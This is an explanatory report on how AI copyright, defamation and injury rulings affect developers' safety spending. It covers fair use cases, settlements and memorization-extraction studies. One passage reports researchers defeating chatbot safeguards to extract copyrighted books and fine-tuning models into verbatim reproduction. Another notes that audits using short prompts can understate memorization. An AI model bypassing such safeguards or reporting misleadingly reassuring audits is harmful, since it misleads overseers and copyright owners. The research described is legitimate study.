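# How Court Rulings on AI Outputs Affect Developers' Incentives for Safety

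## How can a lawsuit change what an AI developer spends on safety?

Generative AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT write text in response to users' requests. Developers build them by training a model, a very large statistical program, on collections of human writing, much of it under copyright. Authors and news publishers in the United States have sued over that copying. Other plaintiffs have sued over the systems' output: passages that match a published work, false accusations against a named person, and conversations that preceded a suicide or a killing. The number of copyright suits alone was approaching 100 by June 2026, according to Cornerstone Research's *Trends in U.S. Intellectual Property Litigation*.

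Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to stop causing it. A developer that expects to be liable has a reason to prevent the harm if prevention costs less than the lawsuits would. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) treats this incentive as a main justification for having a liability system at all. Insurance could compensate victims far more cheaply, because by several estimates the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Whether lawsuits give AI developers a useful incentive depends on when in a case the developers begin to pay and on whether their safety work changes how much they pay.

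### How a civil case proceeds

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges facts and requests a remedy. The remedy may be money, a declaration of the parties' rights, or an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. The defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, and may first file a motion to dismiss. Nobody has proved anything at that point, so the judge ruling on the motion assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy.

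The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) set the modern test for whether a complaint alleges enough for a suit to go ahead. A bare accusation is not enough; the complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. But a plausible claim may go ahead even if the judge thinks the plaintiff will probably never prove it. A judge's refusal to dismiss a suit against an AI developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer did what the plaintiff alleges.

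The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. An AI developer may have to produce an enormous amount of data. On January 5, 2026, a federal court in New York upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, from the tens of billions it keeps, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Two months later, a magistrate judge in the same court ordered the company to produce 88 million more output logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

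Either side may then move for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favors one party. If the case is still unresolved, it goes to trial. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a jury generally decides whether the defendant is responsible and then how much it owes. The plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Few cases reach trial, and most end earlier by a judge's order or a settlement whose terms may stay secret.

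### Why a case costs money before anyone wins it

A developer that loses a motion to dismiss may still win the case, but it now faces the expense of discovery. AIPLA's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025), a survey of American intellectual property lawyers, gives median costs for 2024. For a copyright suit with between $1 million and $10 million at stake, the median was $15,000 through initial case management, $250,000 by the end of discovery and motions, and $350,000 through trial and any appeal, so most of the expense came before trial. With $25 million or more at stake, the corresponding medians were $32,500, $325,000 and $600,000. These figures are rough guides, because only 34 lawyers supplied the copyright costs.

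The large AI cases cost well above the survey's medians. The New York Times, a plaintiff, spent $3.8 million on generative AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to 久遠 (2026), in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*. That is more than six times the median for an entire case in the survey's highest bracket. Of the lawyers who compared the two sides' costs for AIPLA, 57 percent thought that bringing a copyright suit costs about as much as defending one. But a defendant that must search and anonymize millions of logs may well pay more.

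In *Twombly*, an antitrust case against telephone companies, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the threat of discovery expense "will push cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases." The dissenting justices were more confident that judges could control discovery, while the majority thought judges had had only modest success in doing so. If the majority was right, a ruling that lets a case proceed immediately raises the amount a developer would pay to settle it. Part of that amount reflects lawyers' bills, which may be as high for a careful developer as for a careless one.

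### Which rulings bind other courts

Only an appeal court can settle a point of law for other courts. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) sets out the hierarchy. The 94 federal district courts, where trials take place, bind no other court. Each of the 12 regional courts of appeals above them binds the district courts in its own region but none elsewhere. The Supreme Court binds them all, but it hears arguments in fewer than 100 cases a year, while the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000, according to U.S. Courts. A San Francisco district judge's opinion on AI training may therefore persuade a judge in New York, but it cannot control the outcome there.

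State courts are separate from the federal system, and federal district and appeals courts cannot bind them. Copyright is federal law, but negligence and defamation are mostly matters of state law, so developers could face different rulings on those claims in Florida and California for years.

Appeals judges take no new evidence and generally overturn a finding of fact only if it was clearly wrong, so a developer that wants its testing to count in its favor has to prove at trial that it did the testing. Parties that settle give up their appeal, which leaves the legal questions in the case unresolved. If the settlement terms are secret, other developers also learn little about what a similar claim would cost them.

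### Negligence, strict liability and immunity

Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule for accidents, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Copyright infringement resembles strict liability in that good intentions and careful work are no excuse, though a defendant may avoid liability through fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying.

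Immunity bars a claim whether or not the defendant was careful. The most relevant example is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Whether a chatbot's text counts as someone else's information is disputed.

### Filters, audits and records

Safety spending can take many forms, and three of them come up again and again in these cases.

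An output filter is software that checks a user's request or a model's answer and blocks or changes what the system should not deliver. To limit copying, a filter can compare each answer with a store of protected text and stop long matches. It can also check a conversation for signs of self-harm and replace the answer with a referral to a crisis line. The developer pays for this computing every time someone uses the system. A filter strict enough to catch most bad answers will also block some good ones, such as a lawful quotation from a novel, and the developer may lose annoyed users.

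A memorization audit measures how much of its training text a model can reproduce. Models memorize some passages so closely that the right prompt will make them reproduce the text nearly word for word, which is called extraction. In a typical audit, engineers give the model the opening words of many training passages, record how often it continues with the original text, and repeat the test with longer openings or different settings. Most of the expense is computing and skilled labor, and much of it recurs with each new model. An audit prevents nothing unless the developer acts on the result, for instance by adding a filter or by removing duplicate passages from the data and training again.

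Documentation records where the training data came from, which tests the developer ran, what the tests showed and what the developer decided to do about the results. It takes staff time and storage but little computing. Like an audit, it does not prevent harm directly, and much of its legal value is as evidence. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the attorney Lena Kempe advises companies to stress-test their models and record the results, which she calls "a crucial defense" in a lawsuit or government investigation. The same records may also show a jury that the company knew of a danger and released the product anyway.

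### The developer's calculation

A developer concerned only with cost would choose its safety spending to make this total as small as possible:

**C + p·q·D**

Here C is safety spending, p is the chance that the system causes a given kind of harm, q is the chance that the harm leads to a payment, and D is the size of that payment, whether a court orders it or the parties agree on it. The developer's expected liability is p·q·D. This excludes its own legal fees, which it pays even if it wins.

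The formula extends Shavell's standard model. An injurer spends x on care, and an accident that causes harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is x + p(x)·h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays h after every accident, so its private cost is the same sum and it chooses the level of care that is best for society, x*. Negligence can lead to the same choice. If courts set the standard of care at x*, the injurer pays for accidents only if it spends less than x*, so it saves nothing by spending more than x*.

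That result assumes that every victim with a valid claim recovers exactly the harm suffered. The letters q and D allow for a world in which many recover nothing and others recover more or less than they lost. Suppose a safety measure costs c and changes p, q and D to p′, q′ and D′. The developer saves money by adopting it only if

**c < p·q·D − p′·q′·D′**

The right-hand side is the saving in expected liability, and a ruling encourages a particular measure only if it increases that saving. A ruling can make developers pay more without doing so. Suppose a court awards heavy damages for copying books into a training set. Both q and D rise for every developer that did the same, but an output filter changes none of the three quantities for that claim, because the copying was finished before anyone used the model. The ruling gives the developer a reason to buy licenses for its next model, but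 no new reason to filter outputs.

If the court holds the developer liable for each copied passage that reaches a user, a filter that lowers p to p′ saves (p − p′)·q·D, and any increase in q or D makes the filter more valuable. Immunity sets q to zero, so the filter saves nothing in court however well it works. A developer might still install one to keep its customers. Shavell points out that buyers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller an incentive to reduce the risk even without a lawsuit. Buyers who misjudge the risk provide a weaker incentive, and people who never bought the product, such as someone a chatbot defames, provide none through its price.

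Under negligence, q depends on how much care the developer takes. It drops steeply once the developer meets the standard of care, so the developer has a strong reason to reach the standard and little reason to exceed it. The drop is less sharp when courts make errors, and a developer may then overspend to avoid a mistaken finding of negligence. Courts also need more information than they do under strict liability, because they must determine how good a filter should have been and how good it was. Negligence also misses behavior that judges cannot easily include in a standard of care, which Shavell says includes research and development. A court can fault a developer for leaving out a known filter much more easily than for failing to invent a better one.

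Audits and records can move p and q in opposite directions. A developer that finds memorized text and removes it lowers p, but if the audit report reaches the plaintiff's lawyers in discovery and helps them prove their case, q rises. If D is unchanged, the audit pays for itself only if c is less than (p·q − p′·q′)·D, where p′ and q′ are the values after the audit. If q rises far enough, that quantity is negative, and the developer would save money by not auditing.

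Often q is low for reasons unrelated to safety. Victims may never learn what a system wrote about them, or a suit may cost more than they lost. In Shavell's example, a harm is certain to happen unless the injurer spends a hundredth of the loss on preventing it. If suing costs more than the loss, nobody sues, so the injurer takes no care. When some victims do sue, courts can make up for the missing claims by raising damages D from h to h/q, so that q·D equals h again.

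Developers can also cut their own total cost without making anything safer. In the Bloomberg Government commentary, Kempe suggests contracts that require business clients to cover the cost of lawsuits arising from their changes to a model or their high-risk uses of it. Such a clause moves part of D to the client but doesn't change p unless the client demands a safer model in return.

### The kinds of case

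Copyright suits over training concern the copies of protected works that a developer makes while building a model. Fair use is the central defense, and the most relevant safety work is documenting where the data came from and on what terms. Suits over reproduction concern protected text that a model can reproduce or has already reproduced for users. Filters and memorization audits are directly relevant to these suits, although courts have had to consider whether the memorized text inside a model is itself an unlawful copy.

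False statements about real people lead to defamation suits, in which the plaintiff claims damage to their reputation. Developers have no store of protected text that a filter could check these answers against, so they rely more on reducing errors in general and on warning users that answers may be wrong.

The injury and death suits rest mainly on negligence and on product liability, the law of defective goods. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) describes complaints that chatbots encouraged suicide or reinforced a user's delusions before a killing. It also describes a complaint filed in May 2026 alleging that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, an allegation OpenAI denies. State governments have also begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, in January 2026, and Pennsylvania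 sued the company in May.

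## What do the fair use rulings on AI training reward and penalize?

To train a model, a developer copies text when collecting it, again when cleaning and sorting it, and again when feeding it to the model. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether fair use covers such copies for chatbots, and in September 2026 an appeals court ruled on the same defense for a legal search engine.

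### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh, which Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) set out in an article on the search engine case:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. A parody of a song is a common example.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Novels and poems get more protection than factual writing.
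3. **The amount copied, relative to the whole work.** Copying an entire book can still be fair if the purpose requires it.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** A use that takes sales from the original is much harder to defend.

Judges weigh the factors together, so a developer can lose on one and still win the case. Because fair use is a defense, the developer has to prove it. This burden already gives developers some reason to keep records, since they may need to show a court years later what they copied and why.

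### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Later it spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It kept both collections in a permanent digital library and trained models on selections from them.

In his June 23, 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup considered each of Anthropic's uses of the books separately. He held that training was fair use because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic destroyed. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated library copies, even if Anthropic planned to train on some of them. Buying a copy afterward would not undo the infringement, although it might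 reduce the damages.

Alsup found that training was fair use regardless of where a book came from, but that acquiring and keeping pirated books was infringement. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) slightly oversimplifies the ruling by summarizing it as allowing developers to train on legally purchased books but not on illegal copies. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, so Alsup did not have to decide whether such outputs would be lawful.

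Alsup also rejected the authors' argument that Claude would flood the market with competing books. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing writers. In his view, copyright also did not entitle authors to fees for the use of their books in training.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

The claims over the pirated copies were due to go to trial, and in July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. That put an enormous sum at stake because of statutory damages, which are set per work and don't require proof of actual loss. The law sets the usual range at $750 to $30,000 per work, and a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

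Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several objectors have since appealed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

The settlement covers 482,460 works, and by April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of them, according to Silicon Canals. The estimated payment is about $3,000 per work before costs. Anthropic is paying in four installments, the last due in September 2027. Much of the gap between the seven million downloads and the works on the list comes from duplicates and from books whose owners registered the copyright too late to be included in the class. In the developer's calculation, q was zero for many of the books Anthropic copied.

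Statutory damages for the listed works would have been about $362 million at the minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum for willful infringement. The settlement was therefore roughly four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Anthropic still paid far more than it would have spent buying the books. Assuming, for illustration, that buying and scanning a used copy costs $30, it paid about a hundred times that for each listed work.

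The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It gave the company no license for future training and did not release claims over Claude's outputs. The settlement set no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Other developers learned what one company would pay to avoid a trial over pirated books, but they still don't know whether an appeals court would have agreed with Alsup about training.

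### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by 13 authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative but disagreed with him about markets and piracy.

On the fourth factor, the plaintiffs argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but their own expert could not get more than 50 words from any of them. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria rejected this second argument as circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful, which was the question he had to decide.

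Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could have won the case. A model trained on novels can quickly produce huge numbers of new ones, which may take sales from human authors even without copying any protected sentences. He expected the effect to vary with the kind of book and to threaten new writers more than famous ones. But the plaintiffs had barely raised the point and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his ruling applied only to these 13 plaintiffs.

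Alsup had judged the pirated library as a separate use, but Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step toward training and found both fair. He still considered the source relevant, and thought it would matter more if Meta's downloading had helped the pirate libraries survive. He left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them. Two developers that obtained books in much the same way therefore got opposite rulings on the downloads from judges in the same courthouse.

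### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service lawyers use to search for court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each one. Ross Intelligence was a startup that wanted to let lawyers search by asking a question in plain language. Its system returned relevant passages from a collection of about ten million opinions and wrote no text of its own.

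To train the system, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the passages graded "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. The system learned from these examples which passages answered which questions.

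In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas revised his 2023 ruling and decided most of the infringement question in Thomson Reuters's favor without a trial. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the memo questions but differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

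The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed that decision on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The court held that the headnotes were original enough to be copyrighted and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

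On the first factor, Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote. The court accepted that training was an intermediate step and arguably made the use slightly different, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But it called the use "minimally transformative" at best, because Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find the law and Ross used them to build a product that did the same thing.

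*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the rest of the court's reasoning. Ross relied on earlier cases that allowed a company to copy software because its own programs could not work with that software otherwise. The court replied that Ross could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions, and had used the headnotes because that was quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it said. The second factor slightly favored Ross, since the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the third factor, Ross said it had taken only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000, far more than the 2,243 in the ruling. The court held that Ross had taken more than it needed, and that each headnote was a complete work.

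The fourth factor also weighed against Ross, which had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The same court had reached a different result in April 2026 in a case about UpCodes, a website that republished word for word the technical standards that governments had written into building codes. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, explains that UpCodes was likely to succeed on fair use because its purpose was only to tell people what the law was, and because the standards' owner had not proved that the site took its market.

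Critics dispute whether the headnotes deserved copyright protection. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If the critics are right, Ross did not need fair use for much of what it copied.

Ross closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal ended. A startup that expects to run out of money before a ruling has a strong reason to avoid being sued, and a license or a free source may be worth more to it than a good legal argument.

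### Did the appeals court rely on a licensing market?

Accounts of the Ross ruling differ on the fourth factor. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use for AI training wherever a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. That would be a very broad rule, since publishers now license text to several developers. In Brinsa's much narrower account, Ross lost because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

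The opinion itself supports the narrower account. In her opening summary, Montgomery-Reeves says the use was unfair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. She does not mention licensing there. A brief since filed in the OpenAI litigation by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, also supports this account. The Alliance argues at length that lost training licenses count as market harm, yet it cites the Ross appeal only when discussing transformative use. It would have been unlikely to overlook an appeals court ruling in its favor on licensing.

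The confusion may come from earlier stages of the case. Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for training data as well as to Westlaw's existing business, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Lawyers argued the point again on appeal.

If the ruling rested on substitution, a company that trains a general chatbot on legal summaries can still argue that its product has another purpose. If it rested on licensing, that argument would be much weaker, and every license one developer bought would help prove the case against developers that had not bought one. Developers might then hesitate to sign the first license in a new field.

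### The OpenAI litigation

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases in Stein's court. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, and that he had not ruled as of November 11.

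OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the companies copied the works without a license and used them to make products that compete with the publishers' own. On November 6 Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from outside the case. The Association of American Publishers and the Writers Guilds support the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association support OpenAI and Microsoft. The law professors Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag filed in support of neither side.

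Stein must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court for his region, whose precedents help both sides. OpenAI can cite the court's 2015 ruling that Google's scanning of millions of books to build a search tool was fair use. But in 1994 the court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers already had a workable system for selling permission. The Copyright Alliance cites the Texaco case alongside a list of recent AI licensing deals. Stein may therefore find it harder than Alsup or Chhabria did to dismiss lost license fees.

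The Ross opinion may still influence him. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The federal government's views are also in dispute. Ross, which lost the appeal, had cited a Justice Department statement in its defense, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

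### What developers gain by complying

The rulings most clearly reward lawful acquisition. Under Alsup's approach, a developer that buys a book and scans it has a defense for both the scan and the training, while one that downloads the same book from a pirate site may owe thousands of dollars for it. Under Chhabria's approach, the saving is smaller and less certain. A developer planning a new model cannot know which approach a court will apply, so buying the books is a cheap way to reduce the risk of liability.

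Records let a developer prove what it bought. A list of sources, purchase dates and license terms can settle a piracy dispute before discovery becomes expensive. The records need to cover contractors too, since Ross did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying. After the Ross ruling, a developer would also benefit from recording why it needed a particular source and whether a free one would have served. A careful inventory is much less useful to a developer that already holds pirated books, and could help a plaintiff prove willful infringement.

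The rulings also favor products that do not replace the works used to train them. A general chatbot has a better fair use defense than a legal search engine trained on a rival's summaries. But under Chhabria's dilution theory, a general chatbot's defense could also fail if people use it to mass-produce novels. A developer could respond by limiting bulk book-writing, but no court has yet held that such a limit would preserve the defense.

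None of this makes outputs much safer. A model trained on purchased books can memorize them as thoroughly as one trained on pirated copies, and it is just as capable of defaming someone or encouraging a user to self-harm. The Ross case shows that the legality of training is largely separate from the safety of outputs. Ross lost even though its system returned only passages from public court opinions, which even a perfect output filter would have had no reason to block. A filter could help against a claim about training only if a judge treated the outputs as evidence of market harm.

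### Would a broad fair use win remove the reason to keep data records?

If Stein or a higher court held that training is fair use wherever the data came from, developers would face less legal risk over how they obtained it. A company concerned only with cost might then cut back its documentation. The usual reply is that claims over acquisition would remain, as they did after Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training and the company still paid $1.5 billion over how it had obtained its data.

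Suppose that good records cost a developer $10 million and reduce its expected liability by $40 million for training claims and $15 million for acquisition claims. If the developer wins only on training, the $40 million benefit disappears, but the remaining $15 million still exceeds the cost of the records. If the court follows Chhabria and treats downloading as part of training, most of the $15 million disappears too, and the records cost more than they save. The reply therefore holds only if courts judge acquisition separately. In its brief in the OpenAI case, the Copyright Alliance argues for a middle position, in which knowing use of pirated copies would weigh heavily against fair use.

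Some claims over how developers acquired their data would probably survive even under Chhabria's approach. Uploading pirated books to other people is distribution, which is harder to justify as a step in training. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also prohibits bypassing technical locks on protected works, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, and courts have been reluctant to accept fair use as a defense. Canadian news publishers made a claim of this kind against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Mills, though it is still unproven. A developer may also have broken a contract by ignoring a website's terms. To answer such claims, it would need records of how it collected the data as well as what it collected.

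A win in New York would also leave the law unsettled elsewhere, even if the Second Circuit upheld it. Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware and can be sued there, where Third Circuit precedent applies. Until the Supreme Court takes a case, a developer that sells one model nationwide has reason to keep the records that the least favorable court would require. Developers that sell in Europe have another reason to keep records, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, however American courts rule on fair use.

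## Does memorized text make the model itself unlawful, and does that encourage audits?

The fair use rulings on training concern copies that a developer makes while building a model. Copyright owners also argue that the finished model is itself an unlawful copy if it has memorized their work. On that view, a developer could be liable even if no user ever saw a protected sentence, so an output filter would not remove the liability. Courts in London and Munich reached opposite results a week apart in November 2025, and no American court has decided the question.

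### How a model comes to memorize text

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. When it receives some text, it uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Most passages change the weights only slightly, and the model learns general patterns from them, such as grammar. For some passages, though, training makes one exact sequence so probable that the model can reproduce it.

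Repetition makes memorization more likely. If a famous speech appears on thousands of web pages, training pushes the weights toward the same words thousands of times. Larger models also tend to memorize more than smaller ones. Beyond that, researchers know surprisingly little, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026). Even the engineers who train a model generally cannot identify which weights hold a particular passage, so they look for memorized text by trying to extract it. Extracting a passage shows that it is in the model, but failing to extract it may only mean that they tried the wrong prompt.

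### How researchers measure it

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a method that a developer could adopt for its own audits. They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability, R, is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

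**R = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₅₀**

Each r is the probability of the correct token, given all the text before it. If every r is 90 percent, R is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the model would produce the exact passage about once in 200 attempts. If every r is 99 percent, R is about 60 percent. If every r is 50 percent, R is less than one in a quadrillion. Finding R doesn't require running the prompt hundreds of times, because the model calculates each r anyway.

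The researchers counted a passage as memorized if R was at least 0.1 percent. To check that such a result could not be due to chance, they tested a novel published in 2025, after the cutoff for the models' training data. R was below a ten-trillionth of 1 percent for every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

They then repeated the test through each whole book, moving forward ten characters at a time, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. The result is the book's coverage, the share of its text that falls within at least one passage the model can continue word for word.

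### What the extraction studies found

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but there were some large exceptions. The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

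| Model | Book | Coverage, R at least 1% | Coverage, R at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that, given the first few words, it generated a copy of the entire 304-page book that matched the original 99.2 percent. Yet the same model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. A developer that audited random samples could therefore conclude that memorization was rare even though its model had memorized a few books almost entirely.

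Size did not explain all the differences. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent, compared with 4 and 6 percent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of the same size. Developers' training choices therefore seem to greatly affect how much a model memorizes.

Coverage also depends on the length of the opening. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token openings to nearly 80 percent with 800-token openings. A developer that wanted a reassuring audit could get one by using short openings.

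The results for *Sandman Slim* are consistent with the 50-word maximum that the plaintiffs' expert reported in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. The two findings may not conflict, since the study measured runs of 50 tokens, which are usually shorter than 50 words. Still, a more thorough test might have given some of the plaintiffs a stronger case.

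Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders see only the answers that get past the developer's safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025. They asked each model to continue a short phrase from the beginning of a book and, if that worked, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers defeated their safeguards. The attempts did not always succeed, but Lemley and Cooper report that the study recovered large portions of nearly exact text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that additional training could make three models reproduce text from books verbatim, even though these models refuse direct requests for long excerpts. In such cases, the safeguards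 had hidden the memorized text but had not removed it.

### Are the weights a copy?

The U.S. Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work "by any method now known or later developed" and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. The work has to stay in the object for more than a moment. A computer file of a novel qualifies, even though it stores the text as ones and zeros.

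In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that memorized text in a model qualifies too. They reason that if a short prompt produces pages of a novel that the prompt did not contain, those pages must have come from the weights. Nobody can read the text by looking at the weights, but that should not matter if the definition covers any method of storage.

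Lemley and Cooper discuss several replies. Adi Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate system has to turn the information in the scan into an image. The comparison is weak because a language model generates the text itself. The law professor Oren Bracha argues that copyright should cover only copies that communicate a work to someone. That limit might be sensible, but American courts have counted unused copies of software when calculating damages.

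A better reply depends on probability. Suppose a model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts and writes something different every other time. It makes more sense to say that the model creates the passage when a user asks for it than that the model stores it. If being able to generate a text meant storing it, the model would seem to store the other 999 texts too, along with everything else it could write. By the same logic, a word processor would contain every novel that someone could type on it.

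This reply doesn't work for *Harry Potter*, which Llama 3.1 70B can generate the same way every time from a few words. It is also weak for some passages that a model generates with a probability of one in a thousand. If every alternative is far less likely, a search for the most probable continuation will often find the memorized passage on the first try. The reply therefore protects a developer only where a work is truly hard to extract.

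### The Munich and London rulings

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies, arguing that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine songs word for word in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely agreed, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held that OpenAI infringed copyright both by delivering the lyrics through ChatGPT and by keeping them in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

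The evidence resembled the measurements by Cooper and colleagues. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100 percent. OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court replied that memorization served no continuing analysis and only left a reproduction in the trained model.

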